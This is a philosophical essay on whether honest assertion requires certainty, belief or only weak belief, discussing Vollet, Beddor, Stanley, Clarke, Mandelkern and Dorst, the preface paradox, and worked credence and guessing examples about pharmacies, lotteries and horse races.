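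Vollet argues that assertion requires epistemic certainty, not just subjective certainty. He imagines John, who reads his favourite guru's book and becomes completely convinced that he is a cabbage. If subjective certainty were enough, John could properly assert "I am a cabbage". If he had doubts, he could make the assertion proper just by getting rid of them. Vollet thinks an unjustified attitude shouldn't be able to make an assertion proper. He adds a rule, which John breaks, that anyone who considers whether *p* should be subjectively certain of *p* if and only if it is epistemically certain for them.

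In *Certainty in Action* (2020), Beddor also favours epistemic certainty, which he defines as the standing that makes psychological certainty permissible. His norm is stronger than Stanley's because it makes certainty sufficient for assertion as well as necessary. As far as her evidence is concerned, a speaker may assert *p* if and only if *p* is epistemically certain for her by the standards of her context. Knowing *p* is therefore sometimes not enough to permit asserting it.

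Beddor argues that knowledge isn't enough for assertion, using the case of Hugo, a Roman history enthusiast taking part in a study. Hugo gets a jellybean for each right answer, a painful shock for each wrong one, and nothing if he stays silent. He knows that Caesar was born in 100 BC, but he isn't absolutely sure. Beddor thinks that Hugo therefore isn't in a position to assert it. Answering would be unwise, but that seems to be because Hugo would risk a shock for a jellybean, not because he would break a rule about assertion. If he did answer, nobody would think he had wronged the researcher.

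Stanley, Vollet and Beddor all replace knowledge with certainty as the basic requirement for assertion. Speakers still need knowledge-level evidence, because all three hold that if something is epistemically certain for a person, she is at least in a position to know it. That is, her evidence is good enough for her to know it if she considers it properly. Petersen (2019) instead keeps the knowledge norm and adds a certainty norm. Vollet notes that Petersen's certainty norm also requires a speaker to believe *p* on the basis of the evidence that makes it certain.

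The difference matters for the museum guide who repeats the curators' verdict, "It's a Vermeer", without having made up her mind. If the curators' evidence makes the attribution certain, she satisfies Vollet's norm of assertion, though he would say she ought to be sure of it. On Petersen's view her assertion is improper because she doesn't believe it. Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, makes a change like Vollet's to the knowledge norm for a similar reason, which is that a speaker in a position to know something can properly assert it without believing it.

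Beddor and Vollet also disagree about the word "certain". Beddor thinks it always means the highest degree of certainty, although context determines which possibilities of error count, while Vollet thinks certainty comes in degrees and context determines how much is enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether something epistemically certain must be true. Beddor thinks it must, because if Agnes says "It's certain that the show starts at 8" and it starts at 8:30, she would naturally take back what she said, however good her grounds were.

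### Does an odd sentence reveal a rule?

Most of this evidence concerns how sentences sound, and people do sometimes say "but I'm not certain". Vollet discusses Albert, a quiz contestant who is asked when Queen Elizabeth died. Albert doubts that he knows, but he correctly answers "1603". He could add "but I'm not certain" without sounding absurd. Vollet replies that Albert is guessing and not asserting. This reply is fair, since Albert could dismiss "Do you really know that?" by saying that he only guessed.

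The reply works less well for a colleague who isn't playing a guessing game and says "The meeting's in room 12, but I'm not certain". She seems to be hedging at the end of her sentence, when she could have hedged at the start by saying "I think the meeting's in room 12". But "The meeting's in room 12, but I don't believe it is" can't be heard as hedging. Ana's test sentence, "It's open, but I'm not certain that it is", is therefore weaker evidence for a certainty norm than Moore's sentences are for a belief norm.

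Inferring a rule from every odd sentence also leads to an infinite regress. "It's open, but I don't know whether I know that it is" sounds wrong, and so does "It's open, but it's not certain that I know that it is". If each of these revealed a requirement, asserting something would require knowing that one knows it, then knowing that one knows that one knows it, and so on. Some of the sentences must sound wrong for another reason.

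Vollet suggests another reason why "It's open, but it's not certain that its being open is certain" sounds wrong. Mentioning certainty about certainty may raise the standard the speaker has to meet. A defender of the belief standard can borrow this idea. Perhaps "but I'm not certain" draws attention to possible errors nobody was considering, which makes the accompanying flat assertion look rash even though it would have been fine on its own. Mandelkern and Dorst, who think that assertion requires only weak belief, explain the odd sentences differently. The certainty view still explains Ana's sentence more simply, though that explanation may be wrong.

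Tsohatzidis argues in *Three Problems for the Knowledge Rule of Assertion* that even if Williamson were right that people can't assert "A and I do not know that A", the knowledge norm wouldn't correctly explain why.

A rule could explain all the odd sentences without being one that people hold each other to. In *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, Graham (2023) argues that the rules people embrace and enforce, however mildly, don't require assertions to be true, let alone known. People usually accept "Fairly sure" as an answer to "Are you sure?", which suggests that the question is often just a way of finding out how far to rely on the speaker, rather than a mild way of enforcing a certainty norm.

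### Would breaking the rule be dishonest?

Suppose that there is a certainty norm and that Ana breaks it knowingly. To show that she is dishonest, a defender could argue like this:

1. A speaker has the authority to assert *p* only if she is certain of *p*.
2. Anyone who does something that requires authority represents herself as having that authority.
3. So anyone who asserts *p* represents herself as certain of *p*.
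4. It is dishonest to represent oneself as certain when one knows that one isn't.
5. So it is dishonest to assert *p* when one knows that one isn't certain of it.

Williams reports that Williamson accepts the second premise and uses it to explain why people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it. The premise is plausible for a man who puts on a police uniform and directs traffic, but less plausible where everyone expects people to break the rule. Someone driving at 32 miles an hour where the limit is 30 isn't pretending to other drivers that she is doing 30. If people regularly said "It's open" when they were 90% confident, and everyone knew it, Ana wouldn't be pretending to be certain either.

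Whether an assertion is dishonest can depend on what the speaker means the listener to believe about his evidence. In the lottery with 10,000 tickets, suppose a man tells his cousin, "Your ticket's a loser. I'll give you a penny for it." He knows only the odds, but he means her to think that he has seen the results. He is being dishonest, even if he believes that the ticket will lose. Now suppose he says "Your ticket's a loser" to tease her as she leaves the shop where she has just bought it. He has the same evidence and the same confidence, but he isn't misleading her about either. If assertion requires knowledge or certainty, he breaks the rule in both cases, even though he is dishonest only in the first.

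So someone can knowingly break either norm without being dishonest. An assertion made without qualification by someone who isn't certain is dishonest when she knows her listener will think she is certain and she intends him to think so.

### Which kind of certainty could honesty require?

Epistemic certainty can't be the standard of honesty as it stands. If Beddor is right that only truths are epistemically certain, every sincere speaker who made a mistake would be dishonest by that standard. Beddor can say that such a speaker did something impermissible but doesn't deserve criticism. That is sensible for a norm of assertion, but it would be very strange to say that she was dishonest and didn't deserve criticism.

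Epistemic certainty also isn't enough for honesty if flat assertions convey that the speaker is sure. The nervous student with the flawless proof could say "The theorem is true" while doubting it. She satisfies the epistemic norm, but her words convey more confidence than she has.

The subjective norm is a better candidate. Vollet objected that John's being sure he is a cabbage doesn't make it proper for him to assert it. This objection doesn't count against subjective certainty as a standard of honesty, because John isn't deceiving anybody. He lacks what Bernard Williams called Accuracy. If he talked himself into his conviction so that he could announce it, his fault would lie in how he formed his belief, as it did for the father who left the school reports unopened.

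Another possibility is that an honest speaker must *think* that *p* is epistemically certain for her. This standard concerns her own view of her evidence, so she doesn't violate it by making an honest mistake. But she can be subjectively certain of *p* without meeting it. Imagine a woman whose brother is missing at sea. She has no doubt that he is alive, but she admits that she has no evidence for it. If a coastguard officer asks about him and she says "He's alive", she asserts only what she is subjectively certain of. But the officer will probably assume that she has heard from him, and may call off the search.

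If she foresees this, she shouldn't say it. She could say "I'm sure he's alive" instead, and the officer would be much less likely to think that she had news. Adding "I'm sure" makes the claim sound weaker here, which we wouldn't expect if a flat assertion conveyed only that the speaker was sure. This suggests that listeners often take a flat assertion to convey something about the speaker's evidence as well as her conviction.

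## Whether requiring certainty makes honesty unattainable

A certainty standard might leave people with almost nothing that they could honestly say. The objection goes like this:

1. A speaker asserts something honestly only if she is certain of it.
2. People are certain of almost nothing.
3. So people assert almost nothing honestly.
4. But ordinary people often make honest assertions.
5. So at least one of the first two premises is false.

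Stanley accepts part of a similar objection to his certainty norm. He says that if nobody could be certain of anything, speakers would be demanding something of each other that none of them ever achieves. This is a possible result for a norm of assertion, since people can share a rule that everyone breaks, but it is much harder to accept for honesty. People call someone honest to distinguish her from those who aren't, and a standard that everyone fails would not distinguish a car dealer who points out the rust from one who paints over it.

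### Credence 1 and the hundred claims

The second premise is most plausible if being certain means having a credence of 1. Stanley points out that someone with credence 1 in a claim would bet on it at any odds. If she had credence 1 that the pharmacy is open, she would stake her house on it to win a penny. Almost nobody would take that bet, but this is weak evidence about their confidence, because they may just think a penny isn't worth the trouble.

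Bayesians, who treat rational confidence as a matter of updating probabilities, have a better reason for avoiding credence 1 in factual matters, which is that no evidence could then lower it. When someone learns *e*, her new credence in *p* should be her old credence in "*p* and *e*" divided by her old credence in *e*. If her credence in *p* was 1, she gave no credence to any case in which *e* is true and *p* is false. The two numbers are therefore equal, and the result is 1 again. (The calculation assumes that her credence in *e* was above zero.)

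A man with credence 1 that the pharmacy opens on Sundays arrives one Sunday to find the door locked and the lights off. He would have to remain certain that the pharmacy was open. If his credence had been 0.999, he would have started with odds of 999 to 1 that it was open. If a dark, locked shop is 10,000 times as likely when the pharmacy is closed as when it is open, his odds would become 999 to 10,000, and his credence would fall to about 9%.

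People's mistakes also count against credence 1. Rosa is writing a guidebook and is 99% sure of each of 100 independent claims about opening hours. Her chance of being right about all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she should expect to find at least one mistake. To be 99% sure that all hundred were right, she would need to be about 99.99% sure of each. (If all her claims came from a single source and were either all right or all wrong, her chance of being right about all of them would be 99%.)

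With 1,000 such claims, her chance of making no mistakes falls to about 1 in 23,000. She might reasonably write in her preface that some of the opening hours are wrong. But she has also asserted each of them, so her assertions can't all be true. This is the preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson described in 1965.

If honesty requires credence 1, Rosa can't honestly write both the entries and the preface, because someone who was certain of every entry would be certain that the book had no mistakes. A belief standard allows her to write both if she believes each entry and also believes that some are wrong. Her beliefs would be inconsistent and perhaps irrational, but she would be telling her readers what she thinks. Admitting mistakes in the preface makes her seem more honest, which is a serious problem for a standard of credence 1.

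### Lower standards for certainty

Defenders of certainty usually reject the second premise instead. In *New Work for Certainty*, Beddor says he would readily call it certain that Marseille is in France. He can imagine being fooled by an elaborate geographical hoax, but he thinks it would be a desperate move to conclude that people who call such things certain are nearly always wrong.

Vollet compares an airline passenger with a philosophy student. The passenger looks out of the window and says it's certain that the plane has landed. The student has been studying Descartes and says it isn't certain that there is a table in the room, because an evil demon might be deceiving everyone. Both seem to be right, though each can clearly see the thing in question.

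Vollet concludes that "certain" depends on context, much as "tall" does. Someone who says "It's certain that Robert will be here at ten" may have to admit that he can't rule out an exceptional traffic jam. He can then reply that he didn't mean it was *that* certain. Similarly, someone who calls Robert tall can say he didn't mean taller than six feet.

On Stanley's view, certainty is fairly easy to achieve. A speaker is certain enough to say that a store is open if she could properly say, in the same conversation, that she is sure it's open. She doesn't have to be willing to bet on it whatever the odds.

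Stanley treats certainty as a threshold on a scale, and the threshold moves with the context. Beddor objects that "certain" doesn't behave like words with movable thresholds, such as "long". "This line is long, but it could be longer" sounds fine, while "It's certain to rain, but it could be more certain" sounds odd. He thinks "certain" is more like "straight". A television antenna can count as straight despite a dent that would disqualify a satellite's antenna, but in each case "straight" means completely straight by the standard in use.

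Beddor therefore suggests setting aside possibilities that are too far-fetched for the conversation and asking whether any chance of error remains. Suppose a regular customer has a credence of 0.999 that the pharmacy is open, and the remaining 0.001 covers far-fetched possibilities, such as a burst water main. Setting those aside raises her credence to 0.999/0.999, or 1. Ana's credence is 0.8, and her main doubt is whether the hours have changed. If she sets aside the same 0.001, her credence rises only to 0.8/0.999, or about 0.801. So the customer can say "It's open" and Ana can't, which seems about right.

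### Jenny's directions and the parked car

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard doubts that the standard for certainty ever falls low enough to cover what people ordinarily assert. He imagines Jenny, who gets off a train in an unfamiliar town, asks the first person she meets for directions and sets off. The person knows the area, so Jenny now knows the way. Pritchard thinks she could properly pass the directions on, though nobody would call her certain of them.

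Vollet replies that Jenny's setting off at once suggests she is certain enough for her purposes. If she were hesitating, it would seem wrong for her to tell another visitor flatly which way to go, and she should say "I was told that this is the way". This seems right for honesty as well, since the other visitor might otherwise take her for a local.

Vollet also suggests that Jenny's assertion may carry an unspoken condition, such as "if what I was told is true". This would make the certainty requirement too easy to meet. Ana is certain that if the pharmacy has kept its old hours and nothing unusual has happened, it is open. She could say "It's open" without stating the condition, and her neighbour wouldn't know she had any doubts.

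In another of Pritchard's cases, a man is walking confidently to his parked car when his wife asks whether he is certain it's there and whether he could possibly be wrong. Pritchard thinks the man would be unlikely to say he is certain, even though he knows where the car is. Vollet thinks he could naturally say that he was "fairly certain". But on Beddor's account, being fairly certain takes less than being certain, so Vollet may be conceding Pritchard's point. A better reply is that the wife's question brings up possibilities that the man had reasonably been ignoring. If he told her a minute earlier where the car was, whether he was honest depends on his state of mind when he told her.

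Williamson argues that what people can assert depends on what they know, not on whether it is certain by the highest possible standards. His argument doesn't count against a certainty standard that varies with context, because, as Turri points out, people who talk about certainty generally have ordinary standards in mind. But someone may know something without being certain of it even by ordinary standards. Petersen answers that people usually have much better evidence than knowledge requires, so what they know is usually certain too. Vollet agrees, noting that people often have testimony from several sources or have seen something repeatedly.

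Turri has experimental evidence that certainty is still too strict a standard. Participants read about a father in a cabin who hears two loud bangs from the forest during deer season. His daughter asks whether somebody is hunting nearby. Among participants who had to say whether he was certain, 45% answered that he wasn't but that he should say someone was hunting. But they may have taken "certain" to mean absolutely certain, and the choices didn't include a hedged answer such as "I think so".

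### Certainty or a high threshold?

Stanley's version of this flexible standard can fairly be described as requiring only high confidence. Vollet counts his own norm among those on which the justification a speaker needs varies with context, but he always requires at least as much justification as knowledge does.

Suppose that in Rosa's context the threshold for certainty is 99% confidence. She is 99% confident in each of her first hundred entries, but only 37% confident that they are all correct. She would then count as certain of every entry while thinking that at least one was probably wrong, so it seems misleading to call her confidence certainty.

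Beddor's version avoids this, because if every entry is true in all the possibilities that matter, so is the whole list. While writing the entries, Rosa may be certain of all of them together. When she turns to the preface and thinks about her past mistakes, more possibilities matter, and she is no longer certain of each entry. She leaves the entries unqualified, but in the preface she warns her readers not to rely on them completely.

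On Beddor's version, certainty isn't just a high probability. Someone who knows only the odds isn't certain that a lottery ticket will lose, however large the lottery, because people discussing a lottery can hardly ignore the chance of winning. A misprint in the newspaper's report of the winning number may be more likely than a win, but readers normally ignore that possibility.

The possibilities a speaker can ignore should depend partly on what her listener needs. Suppose a regular customer tells her neighbour that the pharmacy is open. If he wants chewing gum, she can ignore the chance that a burst water main has closed it. If he needs insulin tonight and the next pharmacy is an hour away, she should mention that she hasn't been there today. A defender of the belief standard could say that leaving this out is inconsiderate rather than dishonest. But if she knows he will think she has just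 checked, her silence is hard to call honest.

### Belief as credence 1

In *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013), Roger Clarke argues that people's credences vary with context and that believing something outright means having credence 1 in it. Dylan Dodd also holds that belief requires credence 1, because someone who represents something as true leaves no room for its being false.

Clarke (2018), in *Assertion, belief, and context*, argues that if sincere speakers believe what they assert, belief must vary with context in the same way as assertion. On this view, whether a person believes something depends on which alternatives she is considering, so the same state of mind can be a belief in one context and not in another.

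If Clarke is right, anyone who believes what she says is certain of it, so the belief standard and the certainty standard are the same. His view also helps with the man at the locked pharmacy. On his way there, he isn't considering that it might be closed. The locked door makes him consider it, and his credence can be below 1 in the new context.

Requiring certainty for belief would leave people with almost no beliefs if context were ignored. Clarke appeals to context to avoid this result, but *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, a 2024 article in *Disputatio*, rejects that solution.

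Beddor, in *Unsettled Belief*, objects that people often ascribe beliefs to someone who hasn't settled the question. One of his examples elsewhere is a man who says "I believe she's going to accept the job" but adds that he doesn't actually know. Clarke could reply that "I believe" is only a hedge here, as Stanley says of similar sentences. This reply doesn't work for "Her mother believes that she'll accept the job, but isn't certain", which sounds normal and reports somebody else's belief. Beddor seems right that Clarke's account fits certainty better than belief. The account can still explain how people can be certain of ordinary things, but it doesn't show that everyone who believes something is certain of it.

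### Asserting as a proposal

Dinges (2024), in *Assertion and Certainty*, tries to explain the evidence for a certainty norm without requiring speakers to be certain. He thinks that asserting something is proposing that everyone in the conversation act as if they were absolutely certain of it. A speaker can propose this without being certain herself, but if she says "It's open, but I'm not absolutely certain", she undermines her own proposal, which is why the sentence sounds odd.

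One might then judge a speaker's honesty by whether she thinks her proposal is sensible. Suppose that a wasted trip to the pharmacy would take the neighbour 20 minutes and phoning first would take him 1 minute. If he acts as if he were certain, he won't phone. At Ana's 80% confidence, skipping the call would waste an expected 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes, so she shouldn't propose it. If she were more than 95% confident, the expected waste would be less than the minute phoning takes, and the proposal would be sensible even though she wasn't certain.

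But a speaker can make a sensible proposal and still be dishonest. A shooting instructor hands a pupil a gun he believes is empty. It is sensible for the pupil to act as if she were certain it's loaded, but the instructor would be lying if he said "It's loaded" to make her careful. Dinges also relies on a principle of sincerity, and an account of honesty based on his theory would need that principle to rule out the instructor's assertion.

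### Certainty as an ideal

A defender of certainty could also say that it is an ideal that people can fall short of without blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people often see certainty as an ideal against which they judge beliefs and opinions. Vollet similarly allows that an assertion can be improper but excusable, for instance when it is false but criticising the speaker would be unreasonable.

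This excuse applies when misleading evidence makes a speaker think she has met the norm. A speaker who says "It's open" at 99% confidence, knowing that she isn't certain, hasn't been misled, so the excuse doesn't cover her. If her assertion is still honest, then honesty doesn't require certainty, and the first premise is false.

It's also doubtful that certainty is an ideal of honesty in particular. If Ana phones the pharmacy and becomes certain that it's open, she can give her neighbour a more useful answer, but she won't be more honest than she was when she said "It's probably open".

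### Must a speaker be certain of "probably"?

Beddor points out that people who aren't certain can still say "probably" or "It's 99% likely". But if "It's probably open" is an assertion, a certainty standard requires Ana to be certain that the pharmacy is probably open. If she isn't, she could say "It's probably true that it's probably open", but then she would have to be certain of that, and so on.

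If "probably" describes Ana's own confidence, she usually doesn't need a second hedge. She may not know whether her credence is 0.78 or 0.82, but she can be certain that it's well above a half. Vollet treats "I believe" similarly. Someone who says "I believe it's raining" presents it as certain that she believes this, not that it's raining. People can be wrong about what they believe, as the manager who gave men the difficult jobs may have been, but this usually isn't a serious possibility.

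Beddor thinks that "probably" is sometimes about the evidence instead, and then a speaker may be less sure of it. Suppose Ana thinks there's an 80% chance that old signs are right nine times in ten, and a 20% chance that they are right only four times in ten. Her credence that the pharmacy is open should then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. This figure already includes her doubts about the sign, so she doesn't need a second "probably" to express them. She only needs to be certain that, taking everything into account, the pharmacy is more likely to be open than closed. If her credence were close to a half, she might not be certain even of that, and she could say "I can't tell".

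Alternatively, "probably" may express confidence without asserting anything about it, as "Ouch" expresses pain without asserting that the speaker is in pain. Ana would then have no further claim to be certain of.

Hedging would also remove the inconsistency in Rosa's guidebook. Each of a hundred entries can be 99% likely to be right even though there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. But if she wrote "probably" in every entry, readers couldn't tell the hours she checked last week from those she copied from an old leaflet. She would do better to put a general warning in the preface and save "probably" for the doubtful entries.

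### What silence costs the hearer

If Ana says "I don't know" because she isn't certain, her neighbour misses information he could have used. Suppose he can't phone the pharmacy, and getting aspirin today is worth 30 minutes of his time. The trip takes 20 minutes, and without Ana's help he would give the pharmacy a 50% chance of being open. Going would then be worth 0.5 × 30 − 20 = −5 minutes, so he would stay at home. If she says "It's probably open" and he takes this to mean 80%, going is worth 0.8 × 30 − 20 = 4 minutes, so he goes. Hearing "I don't know" would therefore leave him 4 minutes worse off on average.

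Saying "It's open" would also have sent him, but it can lead him to a worse choice. If the trip takes 26 minutes and he is certain that the pharmacy is open, he will think the trip worthwhile, since 30 − 26 = 4 minutes. At 80%, the trip is worth 0.8 × 30 − 26 = −2 minutes, so he should stay at home. "Probably" leads him to the better choice in both cases.

None of this makes "I don't know" dishonest, since Ana can be sincere without being candid. But someone who gave that answer whenever she wasn't certain would often be unhelpful, and she would mislead people if she wanted them to think she had no idea.

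Olsson and Vallinder (2013), in *Norms of assertion and communication in social networks*, simulated a network of people deliberating about whether a claim was true, and looked at how confident speakers should have to be before asserting it if the group was to get at the truth. Requiring certainty was best only in the limit of inquiry and communication, and a lower threshold did better in less idealized cases. This gives people a reason to let flat assertions convey less than certainty. If they all understood flat assertions that way, an uncertain speaker could make one without deceiving anybody.

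## The argument that assertion requires only weak belief

Ana's 80% confidence left it unclear whether she believes that the pharmacy is open. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre argue in *Belief is weak* (2016) that the everyday words "believe" and "think" require little confidence, so on their view she clearly does. Mandelkern and Dorst argue in *Assertion is Weak* (2022) that a flat assertion requires no more than belief. If both claims are right, Ana can say "It's open", and people can often make flat assertions with much less confidence than she has.

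### How little "I think" requires

Suppose John is bringing takeaway food to dinner. Liam gives a 55% chance to Indian food, 25% to Chinese, 15% to Thai and 5% to Italian. If someone asks him what he thinks John will bring, he can answer "I think he'll bring Indian", although he considers it almost as likely that he is wrong. Mandelkern and Dorst use this example when they summarise the case for weak belief, and they go on to a more extreme one. In an office lottery with 2,000 tickets, Claire has bought 500 and 1,500 colleagues have bought one each. "I think Claire will win" seems a natural answer to "Who do you think will win?", though her chance is only 25%. (Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre say that believing something requires thinking it likely, which Claire's win is not in the usual sense.)

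Ordinary speech provides more evidence. "Claire will probably win, but it's not as if I think she'll win" is hard to make sense of, but the sentence is fine with "know" in place of "think". So someone who finds an outcome probable seems already to think it will happen, though she may not know that it will.

Roger Clarke, who holds that belief is credence 1, objects in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* that "believe" and "think" are unrepresentative. He argues that several other English expressions for attributing belief all fail the tests that are supposed to show weakness. If he is right, these two common verbs are weak, but the everyday idea of belief may not be. The belief standard of honesty would then be strict or lax depending on whether it uses the everyday idea or the one these verbs express.

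Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre think that belief is weak but that asserting something takes close to complete confidence. Their evidence includes contrasts like the following. If Miriam has a single lottery ticket, it's fine to say "I think Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose", but not "Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose". On their view, Liam may think that John will bring Indian food, but he shouldn't flatly say so.

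### The case for weak assertion

Mandelkern and Dorst reject this gap. They hold that whenever a speaker is entitled to believe *p* in her situation, she is also entitled to assert it. She may therefore assert *p* without knowing it or being sure of it, and sometimes with a credence below one half. By "assertion" they mean any use of a declarative sentence to communicate, including the predictions and guesses that Marsili's definition excludes.

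Their first argument is that people make weak assertions constantly. Liam can say "He'll bring Indian. That's his favourite." When Miriam says she has entered a lottery instead of saving for retirement, her friend Lucy can tell her she isn't going to win. A host whose 98 guests are each 99% likely to come can say 98 people are coming, although at least one probably won't, just as at least one of Rosa's guidebook entries was probably wrong. Miriam could protest "You don't know that!", but people can raise far-fetched possibilities against almost any assertion, including "My car is parked around the block", and Lucy can stand by what she said just as the driver can.

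The second argument concerns the questions that prompt assertions. "What do you think John will bring?" is an ordinary way of getting someone to say "He'll bring Indian". If Liam were just leaving out "I think" when he gives this answer, he should be able to add "but I don't know", as he can after "I think he'll bring Indian", but he can't. He also can't say "He'll bring Indian" to report Mark's opinion when someone asks what Mark thinks. Defenders of stronger norms can reply that people are free to give a stronger answer than the question called for. That would explain a flat answer from someone who had seen John's order, but Liam hasn't seen it and his answer still sounds fine.

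Mandelkern and Dorst also look at how people report assertions. If Liam says on the phone that John will bring Indian food, his listener can tell others that Liam thinks so, but it would be strange to say, on that basis alone, that Liam is certain. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "Liam thinks so" would be a safe report on any norm. Newspapers say that scientists "think" things the scientists know. The reluctance to say "Liam is certain" does count against a certainty norm, unless people assume that speakers often break it.

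### Rival explanations of the odd sentences

One argument for the knowledge norm is that people often respond to assertions by asking "How do you know?". Mandelkern and Dorst imagine that Liam says he doesn't know what John will bring, Mark asks what he thinks, and Liam answers "He'll get Indian". It would be silly for Mark to then ask how he knows. A defender of the knowledge norm can reply that Mark waived the norm by asking what Liam thinks, much as a teacher who asks for half-formed ideas can't then demand proof.

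They also note that "Are you sure?" is an ordinary response to an assertion, while "Do you think that?" is peculiar and rather aggressive. On their account, speakers must believe what they say, so asking whether they do suggests that they have broken the basic rule. Speakers needn't be sure, so "Are you sure?" is a real request for information. But "You don't know that!" can be aggressive too, which is harder to explain if speakers needn't know what they say.

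Their main argument about the odd sentences uses a quiz show. A contestant has to say when the Seven Years' War began. She says she only knows that it was in the 1700s, and the host tells her to guess. She can now say "The war started in 1760". If the host had asked whether she knew that, she could have said no. But she can't combine the two answers and say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did". On a knowledge norm, this sentence and the plain guess have the same fault, since she lacks knowledge in both cases, yet only the combined sentence sounds absurd. Something else must be wrong with it, and the same thing may be wrong with all such sentences.

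Defenders can dispute the example. Many people would rather hear the contestant say "My guess is 1760", and Vollet would say that the contestant isn't asserting anything. But Vollet's reply doesn't explain why the longer sentence is odd. If the contestant is only guessing, she ought to be able to say so in the same sentence.

A further problem is that a rule of assertion would have to explain too many odd sentences. "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" sounds wrong, and so does "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't". If a rule of assertion explained these, nobody should tell a customer where the squash is unless they would bet their life on it. Stanley and Beddor would say that the standard for certainty rises when someone mentions remote possibilities. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that if the standard could rise so easily, it should also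 rise halfway through a sentence. That would make the odd sentence "It's open, but I'm not absolutely certain that it is" acceptable, because its second half would use a higher standard than its first.

Their own suggestion is a rule they call Epistemic Posturing: while asserting *p*, act as if you are absolutely certain of *p*. A speaker who adds "but I'm not certain" stops acting certain before she has finished the assertion. She can stop in the next sentence, which is why "The war started in 1760. I don't know if that's right" is acceptable. Orders seem to work the same way. "Close the door! I don't know if you will" is odd, although people can give an order without knowing that it will succeed. A kidnapped man can shout "Let me go!" without expecting his captors to obey.

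Mandelkern and Dorst admit that they don't know why such a rule would exist, and that so far it does little more than describe the evidence. Their objections to the strong norms don't depend on the rule. But the rule fits the odd sentences at least as well as the certainty norm does, so those sentences alone aren't enough to show that honest speakers must be certain.

### Accuracy against informativeness

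If speakers needn't be sure, something else has to explain why Liam can say "Indian" but not "Chinese". Mandelkern and Dorst adopt the philosopher Ben Holguín's proposal that a person believes whatever follows from her best guess about a question. A good guess balances the aims of being true and narrowing down the possibilities.

*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) gives a formula for this balance. A false answer has a value of 0 and a true one has a value of *J*ʳ, where *r* is the share of the possible answers that it rules out and *J*, which is at least 1, measures how much the speaker values being informative. The expected value of an answer is *P* × *J*ʳ, where *P* is the speaker's credence in it, and the best guess is the answer with the highest expected value.

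Suppose four horses are running, and Tom gives Bluebell a 40% chance of winning, Juniper 30%, Cobalt 20% and Marmalade 10%. Naming one horse rules out three of the four possible answers, so *r* is 3/4. The table shows the expected values for three settings of *J*.

| Answer | Chance of being true | Share ruled out | *J* = 1 | *J* = 4 | *J* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebell | 40% | 3/4 | 0.40 | 1.13 | **3.20** |
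| Bluebell or Juniper | 70% | 1/2 | 0.70 | **1.40** | 2.80 |
| Bluebell, Juniper or Cobalt | 90% | 1/4 | 0.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| One of the four | 100% | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When *J* is 1, only truth matters, and Tom should say that one of the four will win. "Bluebell" becomes the best answer once *J* exceeds about 9.4. "Juniper" is never the best, because it rules out as much as "Bluebell" but is less likely to be true. For the same reason, "Bluebell or Cobalt" is always worse than "Bluebell or Juniper".

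The best answer also depends on the question. If someone asks Tom "Will Bluebell win?", the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No", and each rules out as much as the other. "No" is 60% likely, so it is always the better answer.

Tom cannot work out from the formula how large *J* should be. Dorst and Mandelkern think its value shifts easily from one conversation to the next, and they allow any value from 1 upwards. In a race with 40 runners, a speaker who valued informativeness enough could flatly say that a favourite with a 5% chance will win. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, model the balance differently, weighing accuracy against specificity without assigning expected values to guesses.

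But credence alone doesn't determine what a speaker may say. Two people may both give Miriam a tiny chance of winning the lottery, but one thinks she will lose and the other suspends judgement. Mandelkern and Dorst say that only the first can properly tell her that she will lose. So their rule still requires speakers to believe what they say, and someone who suspends judgement breaks it by giving an answer.

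### Does "It will be Bluebell" mislead the hearer?

Before the race, Nell asks Tom who will win, and he says, "It will be Bluebell." If she becomes sure that Bluebell will win, she is badly misled. She might stake $10 at even money, expecting to gain $10. But Tom gives Bluebell only a 0.4 chance of winning, so by his figures the bet has an expected value of 0.4 × $10 − 0.6 × $10 = −$2.

But Nell needn't take him that way. In *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) treat a guess as a compressed summary of the speaker's probabilities. In their model, a listener infers that the outcomes the speaker mentions are more likely than those he leaves out. In their example, someone thinks Germany has a 45% chance of winning the World Cup, France 40%, Brazil 10% and Italy 5%. "Germany or Italy will win" is more likely to be true than "Germany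 will win", but it wrongly suggests that Italy has a better chance than France.

On this reading Nell learns that Tom thinks Bluebell has the best chance, and he does think so. She doesn't learn that he puts that chance at 40%, and he might have used the same words at 90%, but she hasn't been deceived.

Quillien and colleagues assume that the speaker knows what the listener will infer and that both have the same possibilities in mind. Real conversations often lack this common understanding. Suppose Nell missed the race and asks Tom who won. He hasn't heard the result either, but he says "Bluebell won". His credence is still 40% and Bluebell is still his best guess, but Nell will naturally think he has heard the result. If he realises this and lets her think it, he is being dishonest. The past tense alone doesn't make his answer dishonest, because if they both knew that neither had any news,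 "Bluebell won, she's the fastest" would be as honest as the prediction.

Mandelkern and Dorst can explain much of this, since they think people in a conversation adjust how much risk of error they will accept. A witness under oath should say only what she is sure of, while a grocery clerk who is asked where the squash is only needs to give a useful answer. But two people can apply different standards to the same sentence. Suppose a tipster sells "It will be Bluebell" to a novice who thinks he has inside information. The tipster's standard allows him to say this as his honest best guess, but the novice's standard doesn't. The rule "say what you believe" doesn't specify which standard applies. Honesty should be judged by the standard the speaker expects his hearer to apply, and the tipster knows the novice expects more than a guess.

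The dependence on questions causes similar trouble. With *J* at 16, Tom could tell Nell "It will be Bluebell" when she asks who will win, and tell her brother "No, she won't" when he asks whether Bluebell will win. He would be giving his best guess both times. If Nell and her brother compared his answers, they would reasonably suspect he had lied to one of them. He could clear himself by explaining that Bluebell is the most likely winner but will probably lose, and telling them that in the first place would have been more honest.

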